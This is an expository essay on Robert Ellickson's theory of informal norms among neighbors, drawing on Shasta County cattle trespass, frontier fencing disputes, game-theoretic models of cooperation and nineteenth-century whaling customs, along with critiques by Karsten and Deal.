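Conditions in nineteenth-century California were also very different from those Ellickson observed. Farmers grew crops for sale, and fences to keep out roaming cattle were prohibitively expensive. A farmer could lose much more than a little grass, and the cattle might belong to a stranger. The liability rule could have affected crops then and still have had little effect in Shasta County in 1982, when wire was cheap and neighbors could telephone each other.

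In *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, Farnsworth describes his study of 20 nuisance cases, in which one neighbor's use of land had interfered with another's. He asked the lawyers on both sides whether the parties had bargained after the court's judgment. None had, and none of the lawyers thought the parties would have if the other side had won. The parties disliked each other too much, or did not regard their rights as something to sell.

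In those cases, the court's decision stayed in place. People in Shasta County did not bargain over their legal rights either, but there the norms had already settled what each neighbor owed. The samples also differed, since Farnsworth's cases involved neighbors who had fought to a judgment, while Ellickson's interviews favored cooperative ones. The results are consistent if law matters little to neighbors on good terms but a great deal to those who have become enemies.

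Farnsworth also summarizes John Donohue's study of an experiment in Illinois, in which the state offered $500 when an unemployed person found a job and kept it for four months. Officials randomly assigned participants to two groups, one in which the worker received the money and one in which the employer did. If bargaining took no time, effort or money, the two offers should have had the same effect, because a worker could promise his $500 to an employer, or an employer could offer his to a worker. People claimed the money far more often when it went to the worker. We can learn little about neighbors from this, since a job applicant and an employer are usually strangers. But random assignment made the two groups comparable, while Ellickson could only hope that the two sides of his straight boundary line were.

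### Straying animals on the frontier

Karsten tested the theory over a much longer period, using diaries, letters and court cases about fences and straying animals from British settler societies in North America, Australia and New Zealand between 1630 and 1910. Ellickson had looked for evidence of nineteenth-century trespass norms and found none, but had suggested that old diaries and letters might contain some.

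Karsten found many people in settled communities who behaved much like Shasta County's ranchers. In the 1830s an Ontario farmer named John Galbraith wrote in his diary that a neighbor's calves had done "considerable injury" in his orchard. He asked the neighbor to take them out and did not mention the matter again. In 1867 the New Zealand sheep rancher Charles Tripp sent a neighbor a stiff, formal request to share the work of fencing their boundary. The neighbor agreed within a week, and Tripp's next letter was much friendlier.

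The first generation or two of settlers got along less well. In Salem Village in 1692, Sarah Holton accused Rebecca Nurse of witchcraft after a quarrel about Holton's pigs in Nurse's field. An Ontario farmer shot his neighbor dead in 1842 in an argument about cattle. In Sydney, Gregory Blaxland's sow kept getting into John Bennett's crops, and Bennett warned Blaxland and then shot the sow. Bennett told the court that no single trespass had been "worth the trouble" of a lawsuit. The court made him pay for the sow but deducted the damage to his crops. People in Shasta County would have recognized Bennett's warning and his reason for not suing, but the dispute still ended in court.

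Relations between settlers and native peoples were worse, because the two sides disagreed about who should prevent the damage. In New Zealand, British settlers fenced their crops and let their cattle roam, while Māori farmers tied up their cattle or drove them elsewhere and left their crops unfenced. In 1852 Bayley, a settler in Taranaki, asked his Māori neighbors to pay half the cost of a fence. When they refused, he left his wheat unprotected and injured some of the cattle that ate it. The owners demanded compensation and seized some of his household goods when he would not pay. Karsten thought such stubbornness on both sides helped lead to war there within a decade.

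Changing the law did little to prevent such conflicts. Colonial Massachusetts required settlers to keep their animals out of native people's unfenced corn or help to fence it, but settlers widely ignored the rule. In one town near Boston, the native residents gave up about 150 acres because English cattle ate everything that grew there. As in Shasta County, people disregarded trespass law, but settlers and native people had no shared norm to take its place, and the result was dispossession and violence.

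Karsten concluded that Ellickson's theory predicted behavior much better than Coase's example did. The theory worked well for established neighbors who shared a culture, less well on the frontier, and hardly at all between settlers and native peoples. An anonymous reviewer of his article objected that the cases of failed cooperation were anecdotes, and that economists expect some bargains to fail when one side knows more than the other. Karsten replied that he had found very many failures among early settlers, and almost no bargaining at all between settlers and native peoples.

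He did not calculate how often cooperation failed, and his sources would make that difficult. Shootings and lawsuits leave more records than a neighbor who shrugs off the loss of some cabbages. Diaries reduce this bias, but most farmers didn't keep them. His cases do show that neighbors can stay in conflict for years when they have no shared norms.

This is consistent with Ellickson's claim, which was only that close-knit groups develop cooperative norms. But it makes Shasta County more puzzling, because many ranchette owners there were as new to the area as frontier settlers and still mostly followed the local norms. One likely reason is that ranching families already had norms the newcomers could learn, whereas frontier settlers all arrived at about the same time and had no established local customs to follow. Ellickson reported that ranchette owners admired the cattlemen and their ways.

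### Return visits

No researcher appears to have returned to Shasta County to repeat Ellickson's interviews. His book led to a large academic literature on social norms, but the researchers who did fieldwork mostly studied other close-knit groups. The finding that closures made no difference to trespass disputes therefore still rests on Ellickson's interviews, most of which he did in one summer and which centered on one closure.

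A follow-up study could test this claim much better. A researcher could use the ordinance numbers on Kirkby's digital range map to look up the dates of many closures and compare them, instead of relying on one. Insurance claims, calls to animal control and satellite images of fields could show what happened on both sides of each boundary before and after the change. Such a study could detect small effects that a sample of 28 landowners could not reveal. It could also check whether newcomers still learn the norms four decades later, when many of the ranching families who taught them may have sold their land or died out.

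## Why might neighbors' norms maximize their joint welfare?

People in Shasta County could give many examples of neighborly behavior, but none of them gave Ellickson a general formula for how a neighbor should behave. He proposed that their norms were the ones that left the neighbors best off as a group.

Ellickson revised this idea twice. In 1986 he expected it to hold in any group without certain "social imperfections", which he had not yet specified. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989), he replaced this exception with a requirement that the group be close-knit, and limited the claim to "the ordinary run of problems". In his 1991 book he changed "wealth" to "welfare". The final welfare-maximizing norms hypothesis is that members of a close-knit group develop and maintain norms that maximize the total welfare they get from their workaday affairs with one another.

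### The terms of the hypothesis

A group is close-knit if its members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough power and information to control the others informally. A hay farmer must be able to find out whose cattle ate his hay and how their owner has treated other people. He and the owner each need some way to hurt the other, or one of them could ignore the other's complaints. They also need to expect further dealings, because a man who is about to leave the county won't need his neighbors' help next year. The members don't have to live in one place. Ellickson thought whaling captains were close-knit, because they kept meeting at sea and in a few ports.

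Ellickson did not try to explain how a group becomes close-knit. Researchers have to establish that a group is close-knit without looking at how well its members cooperate. Otherwise they could blame every failure of cooperation on a lack of close ties, and the hypothesis could never be proved wrong. Frank Ellis counts as a fair exception by this standard, because an observer could have seen, before his cattle first broke into anyone's field, that he needed almost nothing from the ranchette owners.

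"Wealth" suggests money and things with a price, but neighbors also care about company, reputation and a quiet life. According to Yngvesson, the book discusses the benefits of close personal relationships and high social status. Spending an afternoon helping a neighbor replant a few dollars' worth of tomatoes may be worthwhile if it keeps a friendship going, even though it would be a waste if only money counted.

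The broader word "welfare" makes the hypothesis harder to test. An observer can't put a price on a friendship as they can on a fence, so a defender could explain almost any expensive custom by some satisfaction that nobody can measure. The 1989 version guarded against this by counting only costs that members "objectively" incur, which in practice means costs an outsider could estimate.

The hypothesis concerns aggregate welfare, the sum of every member's gains and losses, so a norm can satisfy it and still be unfair. For example, a norm that saves the ranchers $500 a year and costs the ranchette owners $200 raises the total by $300, even if the ranchers never share the gain.

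The sum also excludes nonmembers, so it matters who belongs to the group. If the truckers who pass through Shasta County are outsiders, a norm that let cattle wander on the highway could maximize members' welfare even if truckers died in collisions with the cattle.

Workaday affairs include stray cows, fence repairs and shared water. The term excludes the basic rules against killing and stealing, and customs meant to redistribute wealth, such as charity. Ellickson also thought that a government or trade association would probably do better than informal norms at problems that require scientific knowledge and monitoring over a wide area. A cattle disease spreading across the state would probably be one such problem.

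Even within these limits, Ellickson claimed only that norms tend to maximize neighbors' joint welfare. Costs and benefits are too uncertain for anyone to predict exactly which norm a group will adopt, but he thought an analyst could confidently rule some out. For example, the hypothesis implies that ranchers would not let whoever catches a stray keep it. Under that rule, a neighbor could gain a $375 yearling by leaving a gate open, and owners would have to spend heavily on guarding their herds.

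### Norms and the other sources of control

Ellickson identified five sources of rules that control how people behave. They differ mainly in who does the enforcing.

| Source of control | Who enforces it | Example from Shasta County |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ethics | The person himself | Kevin O'Hara paid for his neighbor's corn because he "felt responsible" |
| Contract | The other party to the agreement | Dick Coombs and Ed Donaldson agreed to add a fourth strand to their fence |
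| Norms | Other people, acting unofficially | Neighbors gossiped about a rancher who was rude when he collected his cattle |
| Organizations | The officers of a private body | Ranchette owners asked the Cattlemen's Association to restrain Ellis |
| Law | The state | Doug Heinz sued Ellis |

These sources often work together. When a court enforces a private agreement, the state penalizes the breach of a rule the parties made. A landowner who threatens to shoot a bull that keeps coming back is enforcing the community's norm himself.

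The word "norm" can mean what people usually do or what they must do to avoid punishment. In *Norms in Law and Economics*, McAdams and Rasmusen (2003) use it only for regular behavior that people also believe is right. They call regular behavior without such beliefs a convention. Driving on the right starts as a convention, because any driver who ignores it endangers himself, but people soon believe that driving on the left is wrong as well as foolish.

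Ellickson thinks the best evidence that a rule is in force is that people routinely punish those they catch breaking it. The Shasta trespass norm meets this standard, since people punished owners who broke it. Ranchers also defended the norm in moral terms.

### What Ellickson thought norms minimize

If norms maximize total welfare, they must minimize the sum of two kinds of avoidable losses. Ellickson divided these into transaction costs, such as the time neighbors spend arguing over a bill, and deadweight losses, which people suffer when they fail to cooperate in ways that would benefit them.

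Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbor's land ten times a year and do $30 of damage each time. Spending $120 a year on fence repairs would prevent eight of the ten trespasses. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | Damage | Repairs | Claims and disputes | Total | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rancher has no responsibility | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 | $120 |
| The rancher pays cash for all damage, at $25 a claim | $60 | $120 | $50 | $230 | $50 |
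| The rancher pays only if careless, at $60 a dispute | $60 | $120 | $120 | $300 | $120 |
| The rancher is responsible, but the neighbor lumps occasional losses | $60 | $120 | $0 | $180 | $0 |

The repairs cost $120 and prevent $240 of damage, so the neighbors are together $120 better off if the rancher makes them. The lowest possible total cost is $180, which is $120 for the repairs plus $60 for the damage from the last two trespasses. Norms are supposed to minimize the avoidable cost above that amount.

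If the rancher has no responsibility, he has no reason to spend $120 to protect someone else's grass. If bargaining cost nothing, as in Coase's hypothetical world, the neighbor would pay him to make the repairs, and the total would fall to $180. The table assumes bargaining is too expensive for that.

A rancher who has to pay cash for all damage makes the repairs, because they save him $240 in compensation. The neighbors then spend $25 settling each of the two remaining claims.

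He also makes the repairs under a rule that he pays only if he was careless. But after each remaining trespass the neighbors argue about whether he was careful enough, and at $60 each, these disputes use up everything the repairs saved. According to Ellickson, people who make norms generally face this tradeoff. A standard such as "reasonable care" can take more circumstances into account, but a simple rule leaves less to argue about. This may be why people in Shasta County held an owner responsible for his animals without asking whether he had been careless.

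Under the last rule, which resembles the norms in Shasta County, the rancher makes the repairs and the neighbor absorbs the $60 of damage from the other two trespasses. If the neighbor put up with all ten trespasses, the rancher would have no reason to fix the fence and the total would go back to $300. So the neighbor has to keep a mental account of trespasses and do something when they become too frequent.

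The example leaves out the cost of enforcing the norm. The norm is only $50 a year cheaper than cash liability, so it loses its advantage if gossip, threats and retaliation cost the neighbors more than that. If a victim shot a $375 yearling once every five years, that alone would cost $75 a year. The example also leaves out ill will, the cost of learning the law and the rancher's own reasons for wanting a good fence. And it assumes that the rancher can prevent trespasses more cheaply than his neighbor, who might protect a small garden for less than $120.

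The ranking also depends on the losses being small. A neighbor has little reason to spend $25 to recover $30, but he would gladly spend it to recover $5,000, and bearing a loss that large could ruin him. Consistent with this, Ellickson found that victims in Shasta County with unusually large losses were more likely to ask for money.

The norm gives the lowest total, but not the best result for everyone. The neighbor bears $60 of damage that the rancher would pay for under cash liability. If both keep cattle and each suffers the same number of trespasses from the other, this evens out. A ranchette owner with no animals loses $60 a year, though that is still better than losing $300.

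### Why a selfish neighbor would follow the norm

A norm that benefits the group may be bad for the person who has to follow it. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, but both do worse if they both cheat than if neither does. In this example, two ranchers each decide whether to control their cattle. The first number in each pair is the first rancher's payoff.

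| | Second controls his cattle | Second lets them stray |
|---|---|---|
| **First controls his cattle** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First lets them stray** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second rancher controls his cattle, the first gets 5 by letting his own stray and 3 by controlling them. If the second lets his cattle stray, the first gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by controlling his. The second rancher faces the same choice, so both let their cattle stray and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both controlled them. Promising to control their cattle would not help, because neither would have a reason to keep the promise.

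Rutten (1997), in *Anarchy, Order, and the Law*, explains how the result changes if the same people play repeatedly. Suppose each rancher controls his cattle until the other lets his stray, and then never controls them again. A rancher who cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in the first round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round.

Whether cheating is worth it depends on how much he cares about the future. Let *d* be the value he puts today on a payoff of 1 in the next round, so that a payoff of 1 two rounds from now is worth *d*². His later losses are then worth 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + ..., or 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Cheating leaves him no better off if these losses are at least 2, his gain from cheating, which is true when *d* is at least one half. If *d* is 0.9, the losses are worth 18, nine times his gain. Rutten uses payoffs of 15, 10, 5 and 0 instead, and the threshold is the same.

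The weight *d* reflects both how patient the rancher is and how likely the relationship is to continue. Suppose each round is a year and he values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. If he and his neighbor have a 90 percent chance of both still being there next year, *d* is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and he cooperates. If the chance is only 50 percent, *d* falls to about 0.48 and he cheats. The theory therefore predicts that Ellis would cheat in early 1982, when he was about to move away.

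Cooperation in this game also depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If they knew, both would cheat in that round because neither could be punished later. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the first round. Neighbors seldom know far in advance when their dealings will end, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

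### Tit-for-tat and evening up

Permanent retaliation is a strong deterrent, but it is a poor norm for people whose cattle sometimes get out by accident, because one broken fence post would end cooperation for good.

Ellickson also considered tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. The player forgives a cheater as soon as he cooperates again, so the strategy deters cheating a little less. A rancher who cheats once against a tit-for-tat player and then cooperates gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. He gives up 3 in the next round to gain 2 now, so he is deterred only if *d* is at least two thirds.

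Accidents are still a problem. If both ranchers play tit-for-tat and one lets his cattle out by mistake, the other retaliates the next year, the first retaliates the year after, and they keep alternating. Each gets 5 one year and 0 the next, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. A second accident can leave them both retaliating at once, so that each gets 1.

People in Shasta County avoided this problem by keeping mental accounts, which Ellickson described as a strategy of evening up. If a rancher refuses to make up for $60 worth of lost hay, his neighbor takes back about what he is owed and stops there, so the accident doesn't start a feud.

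Evening up also works when it is better for only one neighbor to do a job. In his review of the book, Caplan (1992) describes a game called Even-Up, in which the players' total payoff can be higher if only one of them cheats. Ellickson argued that the players would preserve cooperation by making side payments.

Suppose two ranchers usually inspect their common fence together and gain 3 each. One year the first has hay to bring in before it rains. If he skips the inspection, he gains 8, while the second, who does all the work, gains 0. The total is 8 instead of 6, so he should skip it. A rancher playing tit-for-tat would punish this as cheating. Ranchers who keep accounts can treat it as a debt, and if the first later does the second a favor worth 4, both end up with 4.

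The ranchers have to agree roughly on what each favor and loss was worth, and people tend to overestimate their own losses. Suppose each has lost $50 worth of grass to the other but thinks his own loss was $60. Each then believes he is owed $10. If both insisted on collecting, they would be back to feuding. The local custom of putting up with small imbalances prevents this.

Getting exactly even also deters an offender only if his neighbors notice nearly everything he does. If they catch a rancher half the time and he makes up for only the damage they find, he keeps half of what his cattle take. The harsher sanctions in Shasta County may compensate for this. A $375 yearling is worth more than 12 of the $30 trespasses in the earlier example, so an owner who fears losing a yearling has reason to prevent even the trespasses his neighbor might miss.

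### Who bears the cost of punishing

Someone who punishes a neighbor also loses or risks something. A rancher who stops helping a bad neighbor loses that neighbor's help, and a man who shoots a steer could go to jail. A victim may accept such losses or risks to protect his own land, but it is harder to explain why anyone would punish a person for wronging somebody else.

Suppose a rancher's cattle cost each of ten neighbors $100 a year, and any one of them could stop him by spending $300 on a confrontation. Stopping him would save them $1,000 in total, but the one who confronted him would spend $300 to save $100 for himself, so each would rather wait for someone else to do it. Ellis's neighbors may have been in roughly this position, since the fences they built against his cattle protected only the people who built them.

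Many sanctions avoid this problem because they require little or no sacrifice from the punisher. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* (Posner and Rasmusen 1999) divides sanctions into six kinds: automatic, guilt, shame, informational, bilateral-costly and multilateral-costly. A rancher who neglects his fence may lose his own cattle through the gap, which is an automatic sanction. He may also feel guilty. If he is slow to fetch a stray, people learn that he is unreliable and become more careful in dealing with him, even if nobody sets out to punish him. Only the last two kinds require one or more people to go to trouble or expense to punish him.

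Gossip takes little effort, and people often enjoy it. It hurts its target partly because he cares what others think of him. McAdams and Rasmusen point out that believing others think badly of him can hurt a person even if nobody expresses the disapproval or acts on it. Disapproval takes neighbors less effort than any other sanction, though it failed against Ellis.

People need a further motive to impose punishments that are more burdensome to carry out. The punisher may be angry, or feel guilty about letting an offense pass. His neighbors may think better of him for standing up to an offender, and Ellickson's book discusses rewards for people who enforce norms on behalf of others. A community may also expect its members to punish offenders and penalize those who don't, but then someone has to take on the burden of penalizing them. The explanation works best if most of these penalties are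 as easy to impose as a bad reputation.

Punishment by the whole community also requires information. In Rutten's account, a person who deals with any one neighbor too rarely to keep him honest can rely on a broader rule of punishing anyone who cheats him or his friends. But then everyone has to know how everyone else has behaved, and the effort of collecting this information can outweigh the benefits of cooperation.

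Some communities solved this by having one person investigate and leaving the punishment to everyone else. At medieval trade fairs, merchants brought disputes to judges who announced who was in the right, and a loser who didn't pay could expect other merchants to stop trading with him. In parts of East Africa, the leopard-skin chief settled disputes over cattle. He had no power to enforce his decisions, but people obeyed partly because others would punish them if they didn't. Shasta County had no equivalent for ordinary trespasses, and its residents relied on talking to each other. This is easier where a few ranching families know everyone than in foothills that are filling up with new ranchettes.

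### How norms arise and change

The repeated game explains how neighbors can sustain a good norm, but not why they have one. The same threats can sustain bad norms, as Rutten emphasizes. If two ranchers both let their cattle stray every year, neither would do better by changing course alone. Ellickson's hypothesis needs some process that leads people toward the better rules.

Ellickson did not think that anyone had designed the norms. In a passage from his book that DBx (2022) quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, he says that norms have "no identifiable author, no apparent date of origin". In his 1989 essay, he assumes that people who make norms weigh costs and benefits at least implicitly and change the rules when conditions change, but he does not describe step by step how one rule replaces another. Caplan said the book's only weakness was that it had no economic theory of how efficient norms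 outcompete inefficient ones.

In his Reason review, David Friedman suggested that norms that maximize joint welfare could arise through competition among small groups within a society. A few people adopt a rule that benefits them even if nobody else follows it. They do well, others join or copy them, and groups with similar rules merge. When conditions change, the process can start again with a few people trying a new rule. Friedman thought this more likely than whole societies with better norms gradually displacing the others, because that would take centuries and some of Ellickson's examples had changed much faster.

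The Shasta trespass norms could have spread from one pair of neighbors to others. If two ranchers agree to phone each other about stray cattle and not to send bills for the grass, they benefit immediately, whatever the rest of the county does. A third rancher who sees that they waste less time on quarrels can start treating his own neighbors the same way. New arrivals can learn the custom from the first neighbor who calls them about a loose cow.

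Friedman's account also predicts that a norm will not arise if it helps only when everyone follows it, because a small group gains nothing by adopting it first. His example was limits on the number of whales killed, which whalers never adopted. Some of the ranchers' problems are more like this. Two neighbors who keep their bulls fenced in still can't protect the breeding of their herds if a third lets his bulls roam.

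Friedman's story remains a conjecture about the Shasta norms, because nobody observed them forming. But it makes the hypothesis more plausible for dealings between pairs of neighbors, which are most of the dealings Ellickson studied.

### What the hypothesis concedes to Hobbes

Hobbes's solution to problems like the one-round version of the ranchers' game was a sovereign who punishes people for breaking their promises. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fine of more than 2 for letting cattle stray makes a rancher better off controlling his cattle, whatever his neighbor does. If he cheats while his neighbor cooperates, he gets less than the 3 he would get by cooperating, and if he cheats while his neighbor also cheats, he gets less than the 0 he would get by cooperating.

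In a repeated game, the ranchers reach the same result without a fine, as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other. So promises can be worth keeping even where no sovereign enforces them.

But in this game, both ranchers are always there for the next round, with their land and cattle. Suppose one of them could kill his neighbor or drive him away, take over his land and raise his payoff from 3 to 4 every year. Nobody would be left to retaliate, so he would do better by attacking than by cooperating, however patient he was.

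This is why Ellickson's hypothesis assumes foundational rules that secure basic rights "in amounts ample to support voluntary exchange", as Yngvesson quotes him. Each neighbor must have something that the other can't simply take, though they don't have to be equally rich.

This concedes an important part of Hobbes's argument. People who are not safe from each other can't count on future favors, and Ellickson's hypothesis doesn't explain how they become safe. Where the state provides that safety, neighbors can settle trespasses on their own only because the law already protects them from greater dangers.

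Ellickson argued that people can secure these protections without a state, and that once they have them, they can also decide what they owe each other for a stray cow without one. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Rutten lists businessmen in Wisconsin, diamond merchants in New York and ranchers in California among those who cooperate without relying on the state. All lived under governments that punished murder and theft, so their cases don't show that people can secure their basic safety without a state. The East African cattle owners are better evidence for the first claim, because Rutten's source for them is a study of order in stateless societies.

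Rutten was commenting on the legal scholar Jonathan Macey, who thought it a mistake to treat norms and the state as alternatives. Macey proposed that the state should enforce norms in societies that have grown too large and complex to enforce them informally, and that lawmakers should model legal rules on norms that people have developed voluntarily. Rutten was more cautious, because norms that people can sustain without a state may still be unjust, and the worst of them may attract the most political support.

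## Do the customs of whalers support the hypothesis?

Ellickson based his hypothesis on what he saw in Shasta County, so it would fit the county's customs whether or not it was true. To test it, he needed a group whose rules he had not used to form it, and in 1989 he turned to the whalers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Whalers suited Ellickson's purpose because they worked on the open sea, out of reach of any police, and hunted several kinds of whale by different methods. If norms maximize a group's joint welfare, whalers should have had different rules where conditions differed. They also had more to quarrel over than ranchers did. Single whales caught off Siberia were worth more than $2,000, when an average American family earned $600 to $800 a year.

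Disputes arose because more than one ship was often involved in a catch. A whale might escape with one crew's harpoon in it before another crew killed it, or strangers might find a carcass that had broken loose in a storm and drifted away.

Ellickson cited whaling captains' home ports and meetings at sea as evidence that they were close-knit. In 1857, half of American whaling ships were based in New Bedford, Massachusetts. By 1812, 149 men from Nantucket had commanded British whaling ships. Two whaling ships that met at sea often stopped for a "gam", a visit of several hours in which the captains sat together on one ship and the chief mates on the other, exchanging news and letters. A captain who cheated another could expect people in his home port to hear about it.

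### Three rules for a contested whale

Ellickson reasoned that whalers would do best if each ship's share of a whale matched its share of the work, because crews would otherwise avoid any part of the hunt that earned them too little. But nobody can measure how much a harpoon throw contributed compared with a chase, and captains who tried would argue for hours. He therefore expected simple rules that rewarded the hardest work reasonably well, and he found three.

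| Rule | Who owned the whale | Where whalers used it, according to Ellickson |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-fish, loose-fish | The crew attached to it by a line. If it came loose, anyone could take it | Off Greenland, where the British hunted right whales |
| Iron holds the whale | The crew whose harpoon was first in it, attached or not, as long as they kept up the chase | American fisheries, especially those with many sperm whales |
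| Split ownership | The first harpooner and the final taker shared it | Around the Galápagos Islands and on the New England coast |

Right whales are slow and rarely fight, and the British hunted them from heavy boats, so the harpoon line usually held. The crew that had done the dangerous work of harpooning the whale therefore usually kept it. A right whale often sinks when it dies, which forced the crew to cut the line. When the carcass rose a few days later, the ship that had killed it might be far away, and under the fast-fish rule whoever found it could use it. The rule was also easy to apply, because people could usually see whether a whale was attached to a boat.

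Sperm whales swim faster, dive deeper and fight harder, so a crew might have to cut the line to save its boat. Under the fast-fish rule, the crew would lose its claim as soon as it cut the line, so crews would rather wait for another to take the risk. Some American whalers also tied the harpoon line to a drogue instead of the boat. The drogue, a float about two feet square, tired the whale and marked its position. Because sperm whales travel in schools, a crew caught more by harpooning several quickly than by securing them one at a time.

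The rule that iron holds the whale protected crews who hunted in these ways, but captains could disagree about whether the first crew was still chasing the whale. Under a related custom, a crew could plant a waif, a pole with a small flag, in a dead whale to show that the crew would soon return.

In the Galápagos, a crew that slowed a sperm whale with a drogue split it equally with the crew that later took it. The first ship to find a school could therefore slow as many whales as possible and leave the killing to ships that arrived later. On Cape Cod, whalers killed fast-swimming finback whales from a distance with exploding lances. The whales sank and washed ashore days later. By custom, the whaler kept the carcass and paid the finder a small reward. A federal judge upheld this custom in *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), reasoning that nobody would hunt finbacks if any passerby could keep them.

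Ellickson also listed simpler rules that he thought would have wasted effort, and he reported that whalers used none of them. If the whale belonged to whoever physically held it, a ship could wait while another crew wore the animal out, then attach a stronger line and pull it away. If it belonged to the crew that killed it, nobody would be rewarded for wounding it or for recovering a lost carcass. If it belonged to the first crew to lower a boat, crews would launch too early and shut out others who were better placed to catch it. A rule that favored any crew with a "reasonable prospect" of success would lead to constant argument.

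### Explaining customs after the fact

Ellickson warned that his explanation might be "too pat". He knew the rules before he explained them, and he acknowledged that correct predictions would be more persuasive.

The same reasoning could have justified the opposite pattern. If the British off Greenland had followed the rule that iron holds the whale, one could say that slow whales are easy to keep in sight, so captains would seldom argue about whether a chase had ended. If Americans had used the fast-fish rule for sperm whales, one could say that such confusing hunts needed the clearest possible rule. Unless we have figures for how much each rule saved and how much argument it caused, the hypothesis can fit either outcome.

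As Ellickson pointed out, the hypothesis does not easily explain why whalers varied their rules by fishery and not by species, applying the same rule to every kind of whale in an area. He suggested that a separate rule for each species would have been too much trouble, so whalers chose the rule that suited the most valuable one. This is plausible, but it is another explanation made after the fact.

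Ellickson had more confidence in his list of rules that a close-knit group would not adopt, but the whalers' "fresh pursuit" requirement resembles one of them, the "reasonable prospect" standard, which he thought too vague for whalers to use. He took fresh pursuit to mean that the first crew intended to take the whale and had a good chance of doing so. Unlike the "reasonable prospect" standard, fresh pursuit applied only after a crew had harpooned the whale.

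### Overhunting

Whatever the rules did for a single hunt, whalers killed so many whales that they had to sail to ever more distant seas. A single captain had little to gain from sparing a whale. Suppose that a $2,000 whale, if spared, would breed and eventually yield $4,000 worth of oil. In about 1846 there were more than 700 American whaling ships and 230 from other countries. If every ship had an equal chance at the later catch, the captain would give up $2,000 to gain about $4 on average. A norm of sparing young or female whales might have left whalers as a group better off, but they had no such norm.

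Ellickson gave two reasons why this might not count against his hypothesis. First, limiting the catch was a scientific, worldwide problem, which he thought norms handle badly. Second, the New Englanders who dominated the industry might have profited from killing whales quickly, before competitors from other ports could get them, even if the world as a whole lost.

The first reason assumes that overhunting hurt the whalers but was too hard a problem for norms to solve, while the second assumes that overhunting was good for them. If both reasons are allowed, the hypothesis can be defended whether the whalers gained or lost.

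The historian Robert Deal (2010), in *Laws of Honour*, found a simpler reason for the lack of restraint. Before about 1850, whalers generally believed that whales could not be hunted to extinction. By the time they recognized the damage, coal oil and petroleum had taken over the market, so they had little reason to conserve whales. The missing norm is easier to understand in this light, but overhunting still doesn't count as efficient, because Ellickson's 1989 hypothesis counts members' objective losses, including those they fail to foresee.

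In *The Law of the Whale Hunt*, Deal also describes an objection by the legal scholar R. Brent Walton, who argued that the industry had in effect destroyed itself for a short-term gain. Ellickson can answer that he limited the hypothesis to everyday problems. That answer is consistent, but then whaling supports, at most, a claim about how crews divided whales, and provides little evidence about whether they managed their industry well.

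### Swift v. Gifford

Ellickson considered court reports the best evidence of whaling customs, especially when both sides agreed on the custom. Deal read the depositions and trial transcripts from the cases behind the published opinions, and concluded that judges had made the customs look much more settled than they were.

His main example is *Swift v. Gifford*, which a federal court in Boston decided in 1872. In August 1867, the crew of the *Hercules* killed a bowhead, a kind of right whale, in the Sea of Okhotsk off Siberia. As it was dying, the captain of the *Rainbow* rowed up and said that his ship had harpooned it earlier. The *Rainbow*'s marked harpoon was in its body. The second mate of the *Hercules* proposed that each ship take half, and his captain agreed, but the *Rainbow*'s captain wanted the whole whale. They left the matter to the ships' owners, who went to court.

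The lawyers signed a statement of what expert witnesses would say about the custom. It said that New Bedford and Nantucket whalers had always given a whale to the ship whose harpoon was first in it, provided that ship claimed the whale before the other ship cut it up. It seems odd that the lawyer for the *Hercules* signed, since this custom would defeat his client. According to Deal, the lawyer planned to win on the ordinary law of wild animals, under which a hunter owns only what he has fully captured, and did not care how the statement described the custom.

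Deal found that the cutting deadline belonged to a different custom, which covered dead whales found adrift. Judge John Lowell awarded the whale to the *Rainbow* because its crew had kept up the chase, and did not apply the deadline. But his opinion was hard to follow, and in 1881 the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. cited it as authority for the deadline. Later scholars, including Ellickson, repeated the mistake. Ellickson did write in a footnote that the custom was probably less universal than the lawyers had agreed, but he still accepted that it was a definite rule among many American whalers.

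Deal (2011), in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, argues that scholars took the court's version of whaling practice as fact, but that whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk settled disputes case by case, through compromise and a rough sense of honorable conduct.

The testimony in another case, *Heppingstone v. Mammen*, supports him. In 1863, the crew of the *Oregon* harpooned a bowhead and lost it in the ice. The next day, the crew of the *Richmond* killed it. The *Oregon*'s harpoons were still in its back, and a mate from the *Oregon* had warned them that it was his ship's whale. The *Richmond*'s captain, John Heppingstone, wanted half. The *Oregon*'s captain refused, and Heppingstone sued him in Hawaii.

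The whalers who testified disagreed about who owned a live whale with another ship's harpoon in it. Heppingstone knew of no custom on the point. One captain thought the ship that killed the whale could keep it. A mate said crews commonly shared such a whale if the first ship had given up the chase. Another captain thought it mattered who had lowered a boat first, a rule Ellickson believed whalers never used. A captain named Sowle said he could not tell "what other captains minds might be". Yet several of the same men agreed on the rule for a dead whale. The court divided the value of the whale equally.

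People are most likely to go to court where a custom is unclear, so these trial transcripts may exaggerate how confused whalers usually were. Most of the witnesses also testified for Heppingstone, who benefited from any doubt about the *Oregon*'s claim. But Deal found that customs were similarly loose off Greenland, where Ellickson thought the rule was clearest.

Deal's *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* describes an incident there in 1812. Boats from the *Resolution* were helping another ship, the *John*, catch a whale when the *John*'s harpoon came out. The *Resolution*'s crew then caught the whale and claimed it as a loose fish. Their captain, William Scoresby Jr., agreed that it was legally theirs but thought the *John* had the better claim under "the laws of honour". The *John*'s captain was his father, so his judgment may not have been impartial.

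In an 1820 book on whaling, Scoresby nevertheless defended the fast-fish rule. He argued that a crew would hesitate to chase a loose whale if they might have to give it up or face a lawsuit, and that whales would escape as a result. This is some of the best evidence for Ellickson's theory, because an experienced whaler valued the rule for nearly the same reasons 169 years before Ellickson did. But Scoresby also thought that an honorable captain should sometimes ignore the rule.

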